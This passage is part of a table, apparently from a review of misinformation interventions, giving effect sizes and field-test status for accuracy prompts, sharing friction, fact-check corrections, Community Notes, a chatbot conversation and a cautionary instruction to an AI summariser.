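| Instruction to an AI model to be cautious | Accuracy of text | Unqualified causal claims fell to 5.0% of summaries on average | No | No, research papers |
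| Prompt to open the article | Clicks before sharing | 33% more, by Twitter's own figures | Yes | No |
| Requiring a reason before sharing | Intended sharing | False headlines −27%, true ones −14% | No | No |
| Accuracy prompt in a survey | Intended sharing | False headlines −10%, true ones unchanged | No | No, politics and COVID-19 |
| Accuracy prompt as a Facebook ad | Actual sharing | 2.6% fewer repeat sharers for an hour, nothing detectable over three weeks | Yes | No |
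| Correction of a false science claim | Belief | *d* = 0.39, and fact-checks largely fade within two weeks | Mostly experiments | Not separately |
| Community Notes | Actual sharing | Reposts −46.1% after the note, −11.6% overall | Yes | Not separately |
| Conversation with a chatbot | Telling real news from fabricated news | +21.3 points with the chatbot, no lasting gain without it | No | No |
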